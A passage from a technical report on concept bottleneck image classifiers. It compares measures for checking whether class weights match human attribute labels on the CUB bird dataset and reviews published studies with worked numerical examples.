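Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran two tests that help to choose among these measures. They compared a neuron's activations over many images with labels of which images show a concept, but the arithmetic is the same for weights and classes. In the missing-labels test, they randomly changed about half of the positive labels to zeros. In the extra-labels test, they roughly doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones. A good measure's score should fall in both tests, and they required a noticeable fall for more than 90% of neurons.

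The table combines the results of Oikarinen, Yan and Weng with the four-class example. It uses the usual names, "precision" and "area under the curve". They call these "recall" and "inverse AUC" because they treat the activations as the truth and the labels as the prediction.

| Measure | Weights (2, 1, −1, −2) | 3 added | 3 subtracted | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
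| Cosine | 0.67 | 0.94 | −0.31 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Sign agreement | 100% | 50% | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Precision, top two | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 52.8% | 100.0% |

Adding positive labels never lowers precision, because it can only turn misses into hits. If a worker marked every attribute as present, every model would reach 100% precision. The area under the ROC curve has the opposite fault. It hardly changes when a rare concept loses half of its labels, because the remaining positive classes rank as high as before and the few classes that lost their labels barely affect the large group of negatives. Both measures also treat the weights (2, 1, −1, −2) as perfect if the first two classes have the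 concept, although a user might care that the second class has only half the weight of the first.

Spearman correlation does badly because it fully counts how the weights order the classes that do not show the concept, even though the labels of those classes are all tied. When all the weights differ and there are many classes, its highest possible value is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of classes that show the concept. The maximum is 0.87 when half of the classes show the concept and 0.52 when a tenth do. Sparse models add another difficulty because most of their weights are tied at zero.

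Most labels are 0, so a model with only negative weights would score above 50% on sign agreement. Calculating agreement separately for present and absent concepts and averaging the two gives such a model exactly 50%. For sparse models, users of the measure also have to decide whether a zero weight agrees with a label of 0.

Pearson correlation is the best single measure for comparing weights and labels one concept at a time. It passed both tests, came first in another test on neurons whose function the researchers already knew, and doesn't change when values are shifted by a constant or rescaled. It works with the continuous attribute table, whereas precision and the area under the curve need a cut-off between present and absent. It is undefined when every class has the same label, and it means little when nearly all do. If 198 of 200 species have black eyes, the other two determine most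 of the result.

Pearson correlation also detects the wrong sign that the per-class cosine misses. When the redstart's weight for "striped breast" changes from −1.0 to +1.0, the cosine stays at 0.84, but the correlation within the column falls from 0.81 to 0.38. Per-class correlations still require centred rows and concept scores on a common scale.

### A baseline from shuffled classes

Any of these measures will give some values above zero by luck, so a comparison needs a chance level. A simple way to find it is to keep each species' weights but give it the complete column of labels from another species, chosen at random. Repeating this 1,000 times and recalculating the measure each time shows which values occur when the weights and labels are unrelated.

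Moving whole columns keeps each concept in the same number of species and preserves which concepts usually occur together, such as a grey breast and a grey belly. Shuffling the individual labels within a column would destroy both patterns. Black eyes might become rare and an unusual bill shape common, which would make the shuffled labels too easy for the real ones to beat.

For the weights (5, 4, 2, 1), the shuffled labels give an average cosine of 0.63, so most of the 0.94 comes from the added constant. For (−1, −2, −4, −5), the average is −0.63, and the real labels give −0.31, the highest value possible for any arrangement. Comparing with the shuffled baseline therefore shows the effect of the constant even when the cosine is still used. However, four classes are too few for a convincing test, because two ones and two zeros can be arranged in only six ways, so the best arrangement comes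 up by chance one time in six.

The test is much sharper with 200 species. Under shuffling, a concept's Pearson correlation averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(K − 1), or 0.07, so values beyond about ±0.14 are unusual. With 112 concepts, about six will still fall outside these limits by chance, so a few such values are not evidence of a real correlation.

Comparing per-class values with the shuffled baseline shows whether a species' weights fit its own description better than they fit other species' descriptions. In the example, the redstart's weights have a cosine of 0.84 with its own labels, 0.13 with the gull's and −0.26 with the warbler's. In the real table, the baseline for uncentred columns could be well above zero, because a model with positive weights on black eyes and other common properties would match almost any bird's labels.

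The same test is stricter if the labels are shuffled only among similar classes, such as warblers. The weights then have to reflect the differences between warblers, and a general resemblance to small perching birds no longer helps. One can also compare a concept's weights with the labels of other concepts. If the weights for "grey belly" fit the labels for "grey breast" just as well, the agreement does not show that the model distinguishes the two. The purity measure of Alshami and colleagues does something similar for concept scores.

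## What the comparisons have found

Few studies have used such measures. Aysel and colleagues compared the class weights of a bird classifier directly with the attribute table. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, had already compared human labels with two scores that are not class weights. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, used features that have no names, so they compared the similarity between two species' weights with the similarity between their labels. These researchers did not report the chance levels and other checks below, which are calculated from the published figures.

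### One post-hoc model of 200 birds

Aysel and colleagues rebuilt the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues on CUB. The frozen network was a ResNet-18 trained on the bird photographs, and a single linear layer with 112 by 200 weights predicted the species from the concept scores. They tried ten settings for learning the concept vectors, and accuracy ranged from 25.3% to 59.1%. The best setting used 100 photographs with each concept and 100 without it. With 50 of each, accuracy was at most 34.1%.

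The best version came very close to the 58.8% accuracy that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported. However, the ordinary network without a bottleneck reached 75.4% here and 61.2% in the original paper, so the bottleneck lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points here, compared with 2.4 in the original.

The agreement figures come only from the version with 59.1% accuracy. Accuracy depended strongly on the settings, so agreement might too, but nobody has checked.

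An appendix to the paper lists the CGIM value of every concept and every species. This table summarizes the lists.

| Compared with the labels | Lowest | Highest | Below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, per concept | −0.63 | 0.67 | 12 of 112 |
| Average scores, per concept | −0.43 | 0.82 | 48 of 112 |
| Average contributions, per concept | −0.33 | 0.60 | 3 of 112 |
| Weights, per species | −0.02 | 0.48 | 1 of 200 |
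| Average scores, per species | −0.45 | 0.44 | 51 of 200 |
| Average contributions, per species | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0 of 200 |

In the species list that Aysel and colleagues give for the weights form, only the spotted catbird has a negative value (−0.02), although they describe a noticeable number of negative values for both species and concepts. The next lowest species are the pelagic cormorant and the purple finch, both at 0.05. About four in five species lie between 0.20 and 0.39, and the average is 0.27. The concepts vary much more, from "black eye" at the lowest to "plain head" at the highest, with an average of 0.31.

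These averages are far below the 1 that Aysel and colleagues hoped for, but well above what unrelated weights would give. If a species' 112 weights were random numbers around zero, their cosine with its labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a typical species' cosine is three standard deviations above chance. Among the 112 concepts, 92 have cosines above 0.14, compared with about three expected by chance. Both calculations assume that the weights average roughly zero. Adding a constant to a concept's weights would shift its cosine, and only a test with shuffled classes could rule out this effect.

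If a concept's weights average zero, the highest cosine they can reach with the labels is 0.95 when 10% of the species show the concept and 0.87 when 25% do. Given that limit, the average cosine of 0.31 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.35, so the labels account for a little over a tenth of the variation in a typical concept's weights. The weights are related to the labels, but a reader who used them to tell which species show a concept would often be wrong.

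The scores form is the least informative of the three because the zero point of a post-hoc concept score is arbitrary. It looks worst, with 48 concepts below zero, but the cosine can be negative even when the model ranks the species correctly. This happens, for example, if every species has a negative average score for "blue crown" and the blue-crowned species have the scores closest to zero.

### The black eye

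Aysel and colleagues single out "black eye", where the cosine between weights and labels is −0.63, as a reason to doubt the explanations. It is a poor example because nearly all the birds have black eyes. The figures from *DiConStruct* imply that workers saw a black eye in about 84% of the photographs. The share of species with the label is probably higher, since a species gets it if more than half of its photographs show a black eye.

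If a concept's weights average zero across species, its cosine must lie between −√(1 − p) and √(1 − p), where p is the share of species that show the concept. These limits are −0.40 and 0.40 for p = 0.84, and they are narrower for higher p. The reported cosine of −0.63 for "black eye" is outside them, so its weights must have a negative average. Part of the −0.63 comes from that average, which has no effect on a softmax classifier's predictions.

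In fact the whole of it could. Suppose that 180 of the 200 species have black eyes, and that the weight is −1 for each of these and −3.7 for each of the other 20. A black eye then counts in favour of exactly the right species, compared with the rest. The cosine is

−180 / (√(180 × 1² + 20 × 3.7²) × √180) = −0.63

Adding 3.7 to every weight changes them to 2.7 and 0, which leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosine to 1. The real weights are surely less tidy than these, but the published value isn't enough to tell whether a model has learned the black-eyes attribute correctly or backwards.

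The same concept, "black eye", also has the highest value in the scores form, 0.82, but that value is no more meaningful. A model that gave every species the same positive score for "black eye" would reach √p, which is at least 0.92, without using the images.

Other common properties also have negative values, including "perching-like shape" (−0.18), "small size" (−0.09) and "shorter-than-head beak" (−0.08). The value for "grey upper parts", −0.36, is harder to dismiss. If a fifth of the species have them, weights that average zero could give any cosine from −0.89 to 0.89, so the negative value may well reflect a real reversal. Anyone with the weight matrix could settle such cases by calculating the Pearson correlation for each concept.

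### How often the top concepts are present

The concept existence metric is the percentage of top concepts that the labels mark as present, so it can be calculated without cosine similarity. The table gives the percentages that Aysel and colleagues report.

| Photographs | Concepts ranked by | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test photographs | Weight | 39.2 | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| All test photographs | Score | 84.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
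| All test photographs | Contribution | 49.3 | 44.3 | 41.2 |
| Correctly classified | Weight | 48.5 | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| Correctly classified | Score | 85.4 | 82.1 | 80.7 |
| Correctly classified | Contribution | 55.4 | 49.1 | 45.8 |

Concepts picked at random would be present 10% to 25% of the time, so even the lowest figure for a top-ranked concept, 39.2%, is about 1.5 to 4 times chance. It is also far below the maximum, since an average species has between 11 and 28 concepts marked as present, more than enough to fill a list of five correctly.

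The model's accuracy was 59.1%, so the two sets of figures imply that the top concept by weight was present in only about 26% of the misclassified photographs. The correctly classified photographs are the fairer test of the weights, and the top concept was present in 48.5% of them. It was therefore absent from the bird's own labels about as often as it was present. This result is more damaging than the cosines for a method that usually explains a class by its three largest weights.

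The ranking by score does much better, at 84.3%, but the comparison makes it look better than it is. Naming "black eye" for every photograph would do about as well, or better if the labels come from the majority vote. The rate in this row can be high because the largest scores usually belong to common properties.

Contributions fall in between, and Aysel and colleagues base their main conclusion on them. Even when the model is right, the concept that contributed most to the prediction is present only 55.4% of the time.

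Some of these apparent failures may be sensible. In the paper's example of a brown pelican, the labels mark all five top concepts as absent, including "perching-like shape" and "shorter-than-head bill". A pelican has a long bill and does not look like a perching bird, so the model could have used the absence of these concepts to identify it. It could also have given them high scores by mistake. Publishing the sign of each concept's weight and score would show which it was.

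### Whether the concepts are in the right place

Aysel and colleagues ran a third test, which concerns the concept scores more than the weights. For each concept, they drew a heatmap showing which parts of the photograph raised its score. They then checked whether the brightest region, of a fixed size, contained the centre of the corresponding body part. They tested 89 of the 112 concepts, leaving out overall size, shape and colour because these have no such centre. The table gives the percentage of hits for the most important concept. If bird parts were spread evenly across the image, a region placed at random would contain the centre at a rate equal to the region's share of the image area.

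| Size of the region | Chance | Top concept by weight | Top concept by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth of the image | 8.3 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| A quarter | 25.0 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Half | 50.0 | 52.3 | 59.0 |

All the figures are close to chance. The real chance level may be higher than the one shown because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle, so the concepts may have done no better than a blob in the centre of the image. For a white-breasted nuthatch, the heatmap for "grey leg" covered the whole body, and for a rose-breasted grosbeak, the heatmap for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg.

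Heatmaps from a late layer of a network are coarse, and Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may mislocate a concept. Saralajew and colleagues later found similar evidence without relying on such maps. They built models in which every concept score depends on one small patch of the photograph. When they trained these models on the class-wide labels, the patches that determined the scores for body, wing and tail concepts were often on the head.

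This affects how to interpret the cosines. If the score called "grey leg" responds to the whole bird, its class weight describes how the classifier uses a whole-bird detector, so there is little reason to expect it to match the table's entries for grey legs.

### A test with known concepts

Aysel and colleagues tested one model on one dataset. They expect a concept bottleneck trained on labels for individual images to do better on their metrics, but they did not test one. *xAI-CV* repeats their definitions. There seems to be no published replication or application to another model.

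Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) came closest to a wider test in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked what would happen if a rule built from the true labels replaced the learned weights, but they did not calculate how similar the weights and labels were.

Their main test used Elements, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects such as a red striped square. Shape, colour and texture completely define the 36 classes, so each class's concepts are known with certainty. For each method, they first trained the final classifier in the usual way. They then replaced it with the best rule for predicting classes from true concepts, and applied this rule to the model's own concept scores. The rule serves the same purpose as a weight matrix copied from a perfect attribute table.

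| Method and source of its concepts | Concepts correct | Accuracy, learned weights | Accuracy, rule from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, example images from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Post-hoc, example images of a very different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Label-free, CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Label-free, DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

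DINOv3 is another network that can match images with text. VLG-CBM is a bottleneck method that gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects that match a text description.

The learned weights classified nearly everything correctly in every row, but the rule did so only where the scores measured the concepts they were named after. In the last row, the rule's accuracy was barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Weights that agreed perfectly with the labels would have been useless to that model. Its learned weights worked because they were fitted to the scores it had.

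Disagreement between weights and labels in a real model may have the same cause. If so, the concept vectors would be at fault, and editing the weights by hand to match the labels would make the classifier worse. CGIM can't distinguish this from a case where the concept scores are sound but the classifier uses them oddly. The images in Elements are far simpler than photographs of birds, so the size of the effect may not be the same for bird photographs.

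### Sensitivity and presence

Crabbé and van der Schaar studied ordinary networks, which have no concept layer and therefore no class weights for concepts. They compared two scores with the true share of examples in each class that show a concept.

The older score, TCAV, measures how sensitive a network's prediction of a class is to a concept. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors to compute it. The score is the share of the class's photographs for which moving the network's features a tiny step in the direction of the concept raises the probability of the class.

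Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed TCAR as an alternative to concept vectors, which rely on a flat boundary to separate images with the concept from images without it. They argue that such a boundary often doesn't exist. Tigers and zebras both have stripes, but training doesn't force a network to put them on one side of a flat boundary and lions and cows on the other. TCAR uses a curved boundary, which can enclose several separate clusters of images. The TCAR score is the share of a class's photographs whose features fall inside the concept's region.

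For the birds, they fine-tuned an Inception-v3 network on CUB and used the 112 concepts from Koh and colleagues. They learned each concept from 200 photographs with it and 200 without, then calculated both scores for every species-concept pair. They did the same for handwritten digits, with concepts such as "loop", and for recordings of heartbeats, with concepts that cardiologists use. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each score and the true shares.

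| Dataset | Pairs of class and concept | TCAV | TCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Heartbeats | 8 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| CUB birds | 22,400 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

TCAV wrongly linked American crows to yellow wings and missed the curve in the digit 2. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the true association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does, and that the networks had learned the concepts as intended.

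TCAR has a real advantage, largely because of how the measures are defined. TCAR is the proportion of a class's images in which a concept detector finds the concept, and the true share is the proportion in which people see it, so a perfect detector would make the two identical. TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the classifier's score for that class, and it may not, even when every member of the class has the property.

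The invented redstart from the start of the report shows how. In a softmax classifier, the effect of a small rise in concept j on the probability P_k of class k is

P_k × (θ_jk − Σ_m P_m θ_jm)

where the sum is the average of the concept's weights over all the classes, each counted by its current probability. For "white belly", the weights were 0.5 for the redstart, −1.0 for the warbler and 2.5 for the gull, and the probabilities were 80%, 2% and 18%. The average is 0.83, so the effect on the redstart is 0.80 × (0.5 − 0.83), or about −0.26. A whiter belly makes "redstart" less likely, because it helps the gull more. TCAV would count this photograph against "white belly", although the bird has one and its weight is positive. TCAR would count it in favour.

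The formula also shows one advantage of TCAV over the cosine of raw weights. Adding the same constant to a concept's weights for all classes changes θ_jk and the average equally, so the effect stays the same.

TCAR uses only the network's features and leaves out the last layer, which chooses the class. Replacing that layer with random numbers would ruin the network's predictions but leave every TCAR score unchanged. A high TCAR score for "black throat" and the redstart therefore means that the features of redstart photographs contain information about black throats. TCAV, or an experiment that hides the throat, can test whether the network uses that information to recognize a redstart.

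The correlation of 0.86 may overstate how well the scores detect whether a concept is present. A detector trained on the class-wide labels of Koh and colleagues can succeed by recognizing the species, as concept bottlenecks do. The correlation also pools all 22,400 pairs, so scores can raise it just by reflecting how common each concept is. If concepts occur in 20% of species on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between concepts, and every true share is 0 or 1, then scoring each concept by its frequency alone, with the same score for every bird, would give a correlation of 0.38.

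TCAR differs from TCAV in using a more flexible boundary and in counting the photographs on the positive side of it, rather than measuring how sensitive the class prediction is to the concept. The boundary clearly matters, because the curved one classified new examples of the concepts more accurately than the flat one, especially in the deeper layers. Counting the photographs on the positive side of the flat boundary would separate the two effects. If that count also matched the labels much better than TCAV, the change in what the score measures would explain most of the gap.

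### Comparing species when the features have no names

The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) of Norrenbrock and colleagues has class weights that are easy to read. Each species has a weight of 1 for exactly five features and 0 for all others. The model has no bias term, so a species' score is the sum of its five features.

The CUB model starts as a trained ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features. An optimization program selects 50 of these and assigns five to each species, favouring features with high values in photographs of that species and avoiding near-duplicates. No two species may have the same five. The network then trains further with this assignment fixed, so that each feature adapts to what its species have in common. The resulting model classified 85.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 86.6% for the ordinary network.

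The features have no names, so no row of the weight matrix can be matched to "black throat" in the table. Norrenbrock and colleagues compare pairs of species instead. If people describe two species in nearly the same way, the model should give them nearly the same weights.

The calculation has four steps.

1. Take each species' row in the continuous attribute table, which has 312 entries, and calculate the cosine for every pair of species.
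2. Keep the 25 pairs with the highest cosines.
3. For the same 25 pairs, calculate the cosine between the two species' weights in the model.
4. Divide the sum of the 25 model cosines by the sum of the 25 label cosines.

The result, called Structural Grounding, is a percentage. In QPM, each species has five weights of one and the rest are zero, so its weight vector has length √5, and the model cosine between two species is the number of features they share divided by 5. The maximum is 0.8, for two species that share four features, because no two species share all five.

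The shiny cowbird and the bronzed cowbird are such a pair, with a label cosine of 0.97. QPM gives them four features in common. The fifth feature responds to the bronzed cowbird's red eye, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two species apart.

| Model | Features in total | Features per species | Structural Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 34.0 |
| Sparse layer on an ordinary network | 809 | 5 | 2.5 |
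| PIP-Net | 731 | 12 | 6.7 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 13.9 |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 47.9 |

PIP-Net and ProtoPool compare parts of an image with examples learned in training. The SLDD-Model and Q-SENN are earlier models from the same group.

If the cowbirds' 0.97 is typical of the 25 pairs, a value of 47.9 means that the two species in a pair share an average of 2.3 of their five features. Two random sets of five features out of 50 would share half a feature on average, for a value of about 10. QPM has therefore learned much of the resemblance that people see, without any attribute labels in training.

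The 2.5 for the sparse layer is much weaker evidence of resemblance. With 809 features, two random sets of five share only 0.03 features on average, and the chance level is below 1. Two blackbird species could have weights on different features that both respond to black wings, and the cosine between their weights would be zero. The fairest comparison for QPM is with the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN, which also have 50 features and about five per species. QPM scores clearly higher than both, although those two models allow negative weights, which can lower the cosine of a similar pair.

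The comparison with the ordinary network's 34.0 is less reliable. Adding the same constant to one feature's weight for every species changes no predictions, just as with named concepts, but it does change the cosines between species. For example, if two species have weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), their cosine is −1. Adding 3 to each weight gives (4, 2) and (2, 4), which have a cosine of 0.8. Large enough constants would raise the ordinary network's value above QPM's. QPM's value can't be changed this way because its weights are restricted to 0 and 1.

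### What Structural Grounding misses

A classifier with named concepts would score 100% on Structural Grounding even if its weights were the attribute table with every sign changed, so that a black throat counted against every species that has one. This is because similar species would still have similar weights. CGIM would be −1 for every species. Shuffling the names of the concepts would also leave Structural Grounding unchanged.

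The measure also does not penalize a model for treating different birds alike, because it counts only the 25 most similar of CUB's 19,900 pairs of species. A model that gave all 200 species identical weights would have a cosine of 1 for every pair and would score slightly above 100%, even though it could not tell any of the species apart. QPM's rule against identical sets prevents this extreme, and the model's accuracy shows that it does distinguish the birds. For other models, Structural Grounding means little without the accuracy. Correlating the two sets of cosines over all the pairs would be a stricter test.

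Norrenbrock and colleagues had no attribute table for ImageNet, so they used CLIP's similarity between class names instead, taking the 1,250 most similar pairs. QPM scored 34.5, compared with 33.2 for Q-SENN, 36.9 for the SLDD-Model and 17.9 for the ordinary network. The researchers acknowledge that class names are a poor substitute for attributes. CLIP similarity was higher for "hog" and "tank" than for "Rottweiler" and "Doberman", and two classes are named "crane", one a bird and the other a machine.

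The measure also cannot show what a feature responds to. Norrenbrock and colleagues examined the red-eye feature that separates the two cowbirds. In photographs of only those two species, the feature was higher by nearly four times its average value when a worker had marked a red eye. Across all 200 species, most of this sensitivity disappeared, because the feature also responds to other things in less similar birds. They suspect that many of QPM's features have one meaning among close relatives and several across the whole dataset. Calling this feature "red eye" would be right for cowbirds but misleading for many other species that have a weight of 1 on it.

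## Why different weights can give the same predictions

Aysel and colleagues found average cosines of about 0.3 between weights and labels. If its concept scores were exact, a classifier could have a cosine of 1 for every species and every concept and name every bird correctly. But training does little to favor that classifier, because many others would be just as accurate.

### The labels themselves as weights

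Suppose we copy the attribute table into the weight matrix, so that θ_jk = V_jk, and give each class a bias of minus half the squared length of its label vector. The score of class k is then

s_k = Σ_j V_jk u_j − ½ Σ_j V_jk²

The squared distance between a photograph's concept scores and the labels of class k is

Σ_j (u_j − V_jk)² = Σ_j u_j² − 2 s_k

The sum of the u_j² is the same for every class, so the class with the highest score is the one whose labels are nearest to the concept scores. If the concept scores equal the labels of the correct class, the distance to that class is zero, so the classifier makes no mistakes as long as no other class has exactly the same labels.

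The table applies this rule to the three invented birds. The concepts are listed in the order black throat, orange wing, white belly and striped breast. With yes-or-no labels, the bias is −0.5 times the number of concepts the bird has, which gives −1.5 for the redstart and −0.5 for each of the others.

| Concept scores | Redstart | Warbler | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact redstart (1, 1, 1, 0) | **1.5** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
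| Exact warbler (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1.5 | **0.5** | −0.5 |
| Exact gull (0, 0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | **0.5** |
| Redstart with its throat hidden (0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The biases are necessary. Without them, the exact gull scores of both the gull and the redstart would be 1, because the redstart has a white belly too.

The last row is the photograph from the start of the report. The labels produce a tie between redstart and gull, while the invented trained weights gave the redstart 80%. If two species differ in d concepts, the nearest-label rule is guaranteed to choose correctly between them only if the squared errors in the concept scores add up to less than d/4. The redstart and the gull differ in two concepts, so the limit is 0.5, and the squared errors for this photograph add up to 0.6.

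This classifier would identify every bird correctly from the labels in CUB's binary table, because no two species have the same set of labels. Real concept scores are less accurate than these labels.

### Classifiers that take their weights from a table

Some classifiers get their links between concepts and classes from labels or other prior knowledge. In 2009, Christoph Lampert and colleagues used attributes to recognize classes for which they had no training photographs, so the links had to come from a table. Their method learned to detect attributes in photographs of other classes, then chose the new class whose attributes in the table fitted best. It treated the attributes as independent and multiplied their probabilities. The logarithm of such a product is a weighted sum with the labels as weights, plus constants.

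Panousis and Marcos trace concept bottlenecks back to this work. They report that methods soon followed, such as the attribute label embedding of Akata and colleagues (2013), that trained the attribute step to get the final class right. This improved classification, but the methods often predicted individual attributes less accurately. Classifiers could also do well on an attribute that is not visible by using whatever tended to appear with it.

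Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced SupCBM, a classifier with fixed weights, in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked GPT-4 for five visible parts of each class and six typical shapes, colours or sizes of each part, which gives up to 30 concepts per class. The weight is 1 if GPT-4 listed the concept for the class and 0 otherwise. SupCBM has no bias term, which makes little difference because the nearest-label rule would give classes with equally long lists the same bias.

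Training changes only the layer that computes the concept scores. For each photograph, CLIP picks the two best-fitting descriptions of each part from the list for the photograph's true class. The layer learns to give these ten concepts high scores and to make the sum for the correct class the highest. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in percent, with that of LaBo and of a classifier that uses the network's unnamed features.

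| Dataset | SupCBM | LaBo | Unnamed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 86.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | 83.3 | 82.0 | 84.1 |

Fixing the weights therefore barely reduces accuracy. But SupCBM's weights matched GPT-4's list exactly before the model was trained on any photographs, so the match is no evidence of what the model learned. Comparing the weights with CUB's attribute table would test how accurately GPT-4 describes birds.

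The model learns the concept scores, which can adapt to the fixed weights. Suppose GPT-4 lists "black throat" for the redstart but omits it for another black-throated species. Photographs of the other species are then never labelled with that concept during training, so the layer learns to give them a low score for it, and the "black throat" score partly indicates whether the bird is a redstart.

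Sun and colleagues argue that their design eliminates leakage, because only concepts that two classes do not share can separate them. That is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that the scores measure those concepts. They also removed the most important concepts step by step. Accuracy fell faster in SupCBM than in LaBo or in a version of SupCBM with learned weights, which they take as a sign of little leakage. But accuracy would also fall sharply after removing a score that detects redstarts instead of the concept it is named after, so the test cannot rule out such a score.

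### Why training rarely finds those weights

In the independent version of Koh and colleagues' model, the last layer learns from the class-wide labels, which contain only 200 distinct concept vectors, however many photographs there are. The layer names every bird correctly if it gives the right species the highest score on each of these vectors. The labels allow the right species to outscore the others by a margin, so small changes to any of the 22,400 weights leave every answer correct.

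Training also favors weights that differ from the label weights, because it rewards higher probabilities for the correct species. If two species differ in one concept, the label weights put their scores only 0.5 apart, so the softmax would give the correct one just 62% even with no other species to choose from. Training can raise this probability by scaling up all weights and biases by the same factor, which leaves every cosine unchanged. It can also increase only the weights that separate similar species, which changes the cosines.

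Some changes to the weights do not affect the scores. In the three-bird table, black throats and orange wings always occur together, so only the sum of their weights matters. The table below shows three pairs of weights for the redstart, with weights of zero for the other birds.

| Weights for black throat and orange wing | Added to redstart's score, exact labels | Cosine with the labels (1, 1) | Added for the photograph with the hidden throat |
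|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| (5, −3) | 2 | 0.24 | −0.6 |

All three pairs give identical outputs on the training labels. A reader of the first pair would conclude that orange wings do not matter, while a reader of the third would conclude that they count against the redstart. The pairs give different outputs when the two scores differ, as they do in the photograph. Only training examples with one property but not the other could show which pair is right.

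Different weights can also give the same scores when exactly one attribute in a group is always present. For example, suppose every species has either a solid or a striped wing, never both. For a solid-winged species, weights of (2, 0) with a bias of 0 give the same scores as (1, −1) with a bias of 1, or (0, −2) with a bias of 2. The cosines between these weights and the labels (1, 0) are 1, 0.71 and 0. Each species can have its own shift of this kind, so centring each concept's weights over the classes does not remove this ambiguity. The ambiguity is only approximate in CUB's binary table, where the labels in a group do not always add up to one.

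Having more concepts than features has a stronger effect. The label-free ImageNet model computes 4,505 concept scores as weighted sums of 2,048 features. There are therefore at least 2,457 independent ways to change a class's weights, adjusting its bias where necessary, without changing its score for any possible image.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in general, for models trained without concept labels. In its example, a model sees two handwritten digits and has to decide whether their sum is odd. The training pairs include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can get all of them right by recording each digit as 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtracting the second number from the first. For an even–odd pair, it would answer −1 instead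 of 1. The paper proves that the number of such unintended solutions can grow exponentially, and that the rule from concepts to classes can be wrong even when the concepts are right. Concept labels help with the concepts, but according to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) they do not necessarily recover the correct rule.

### What the penalties choose

When several sets of weights fit equally well, the penalty on large weights determines which set is learned. The table shows the penalties for the three pairs above, before multiplication by λ. The elastic net uses α = 0.99, as in the post-hoc and label-free models.

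| Weights | Squared | Absolute value | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2.02 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| (5, −3) | 34 | 8 | 8.26 |

All three penalties are high for (5, −3), the most misleading pair, so a classifier trained with any of them is unlikely to learn it. The squared penalty is clearly lowest for equal weights. The absolute-value penalty is the same for (2, 0), (1, 1) and any other split without negative weights. The elastic net penalty is also lowest for equal weights, but only by 1%.

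Such a slight preference is easy to overturn. If the orange-wing score is always 5% higher than the black-throat score, the weights that add 2 to the redstart's score with the smallest squared penalty are about (0.95, 1.00). Under the other two penalties, the best weights are (0, 1.90), and the explanation omits black throats. If the black-throat score is higher instead, the explanation omits orange wings. A small difference in scale, unrelated to redstarts, can therefore determine which concept appears in a sparse model's explanation.

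*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) examines when linear regression with an absolute-value penalty has more than one best solution. In one example with five observations and ten predictors, two algorithms returned different solutions. If the predictors come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one. Concept scores predicted from photographs vary continuously, so they should usually give a unique solution, but yes-or-no labels may not. Even a unique solution can change completely when the scores change slightly, as in the 5% example.

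Sparsity also limits how well weights can match a full description. If a species has m concepts marked as present and the model gives it only s nonzero weights, with s no larger than m, the cosine cannot exceed √(s/m). With 20 concepts present, five weights can reach at most 0.50 and ten weights 0.71, even if all of them are on correct concepts. The same limit applies to a concept that 40 species show but the model uses for only ten. For sparse models, the share of positive weights whose concepts are present is a fairer measure, because it does not penalize omitted concepts.

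Researchers control the length of an explanation by choosing the strength of the penalty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the birds and 2.0 for CIFAR-100, so the penalty probably set far fewer of the bird weights to zero. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) varied the penalty to produce explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts in total. Most survey participants preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Readers' preference for shorter explanations is a sensible reason to use a strong penalty, but it means that a concept can be missing because the explanation was kept short.

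### How much explanations change in practice

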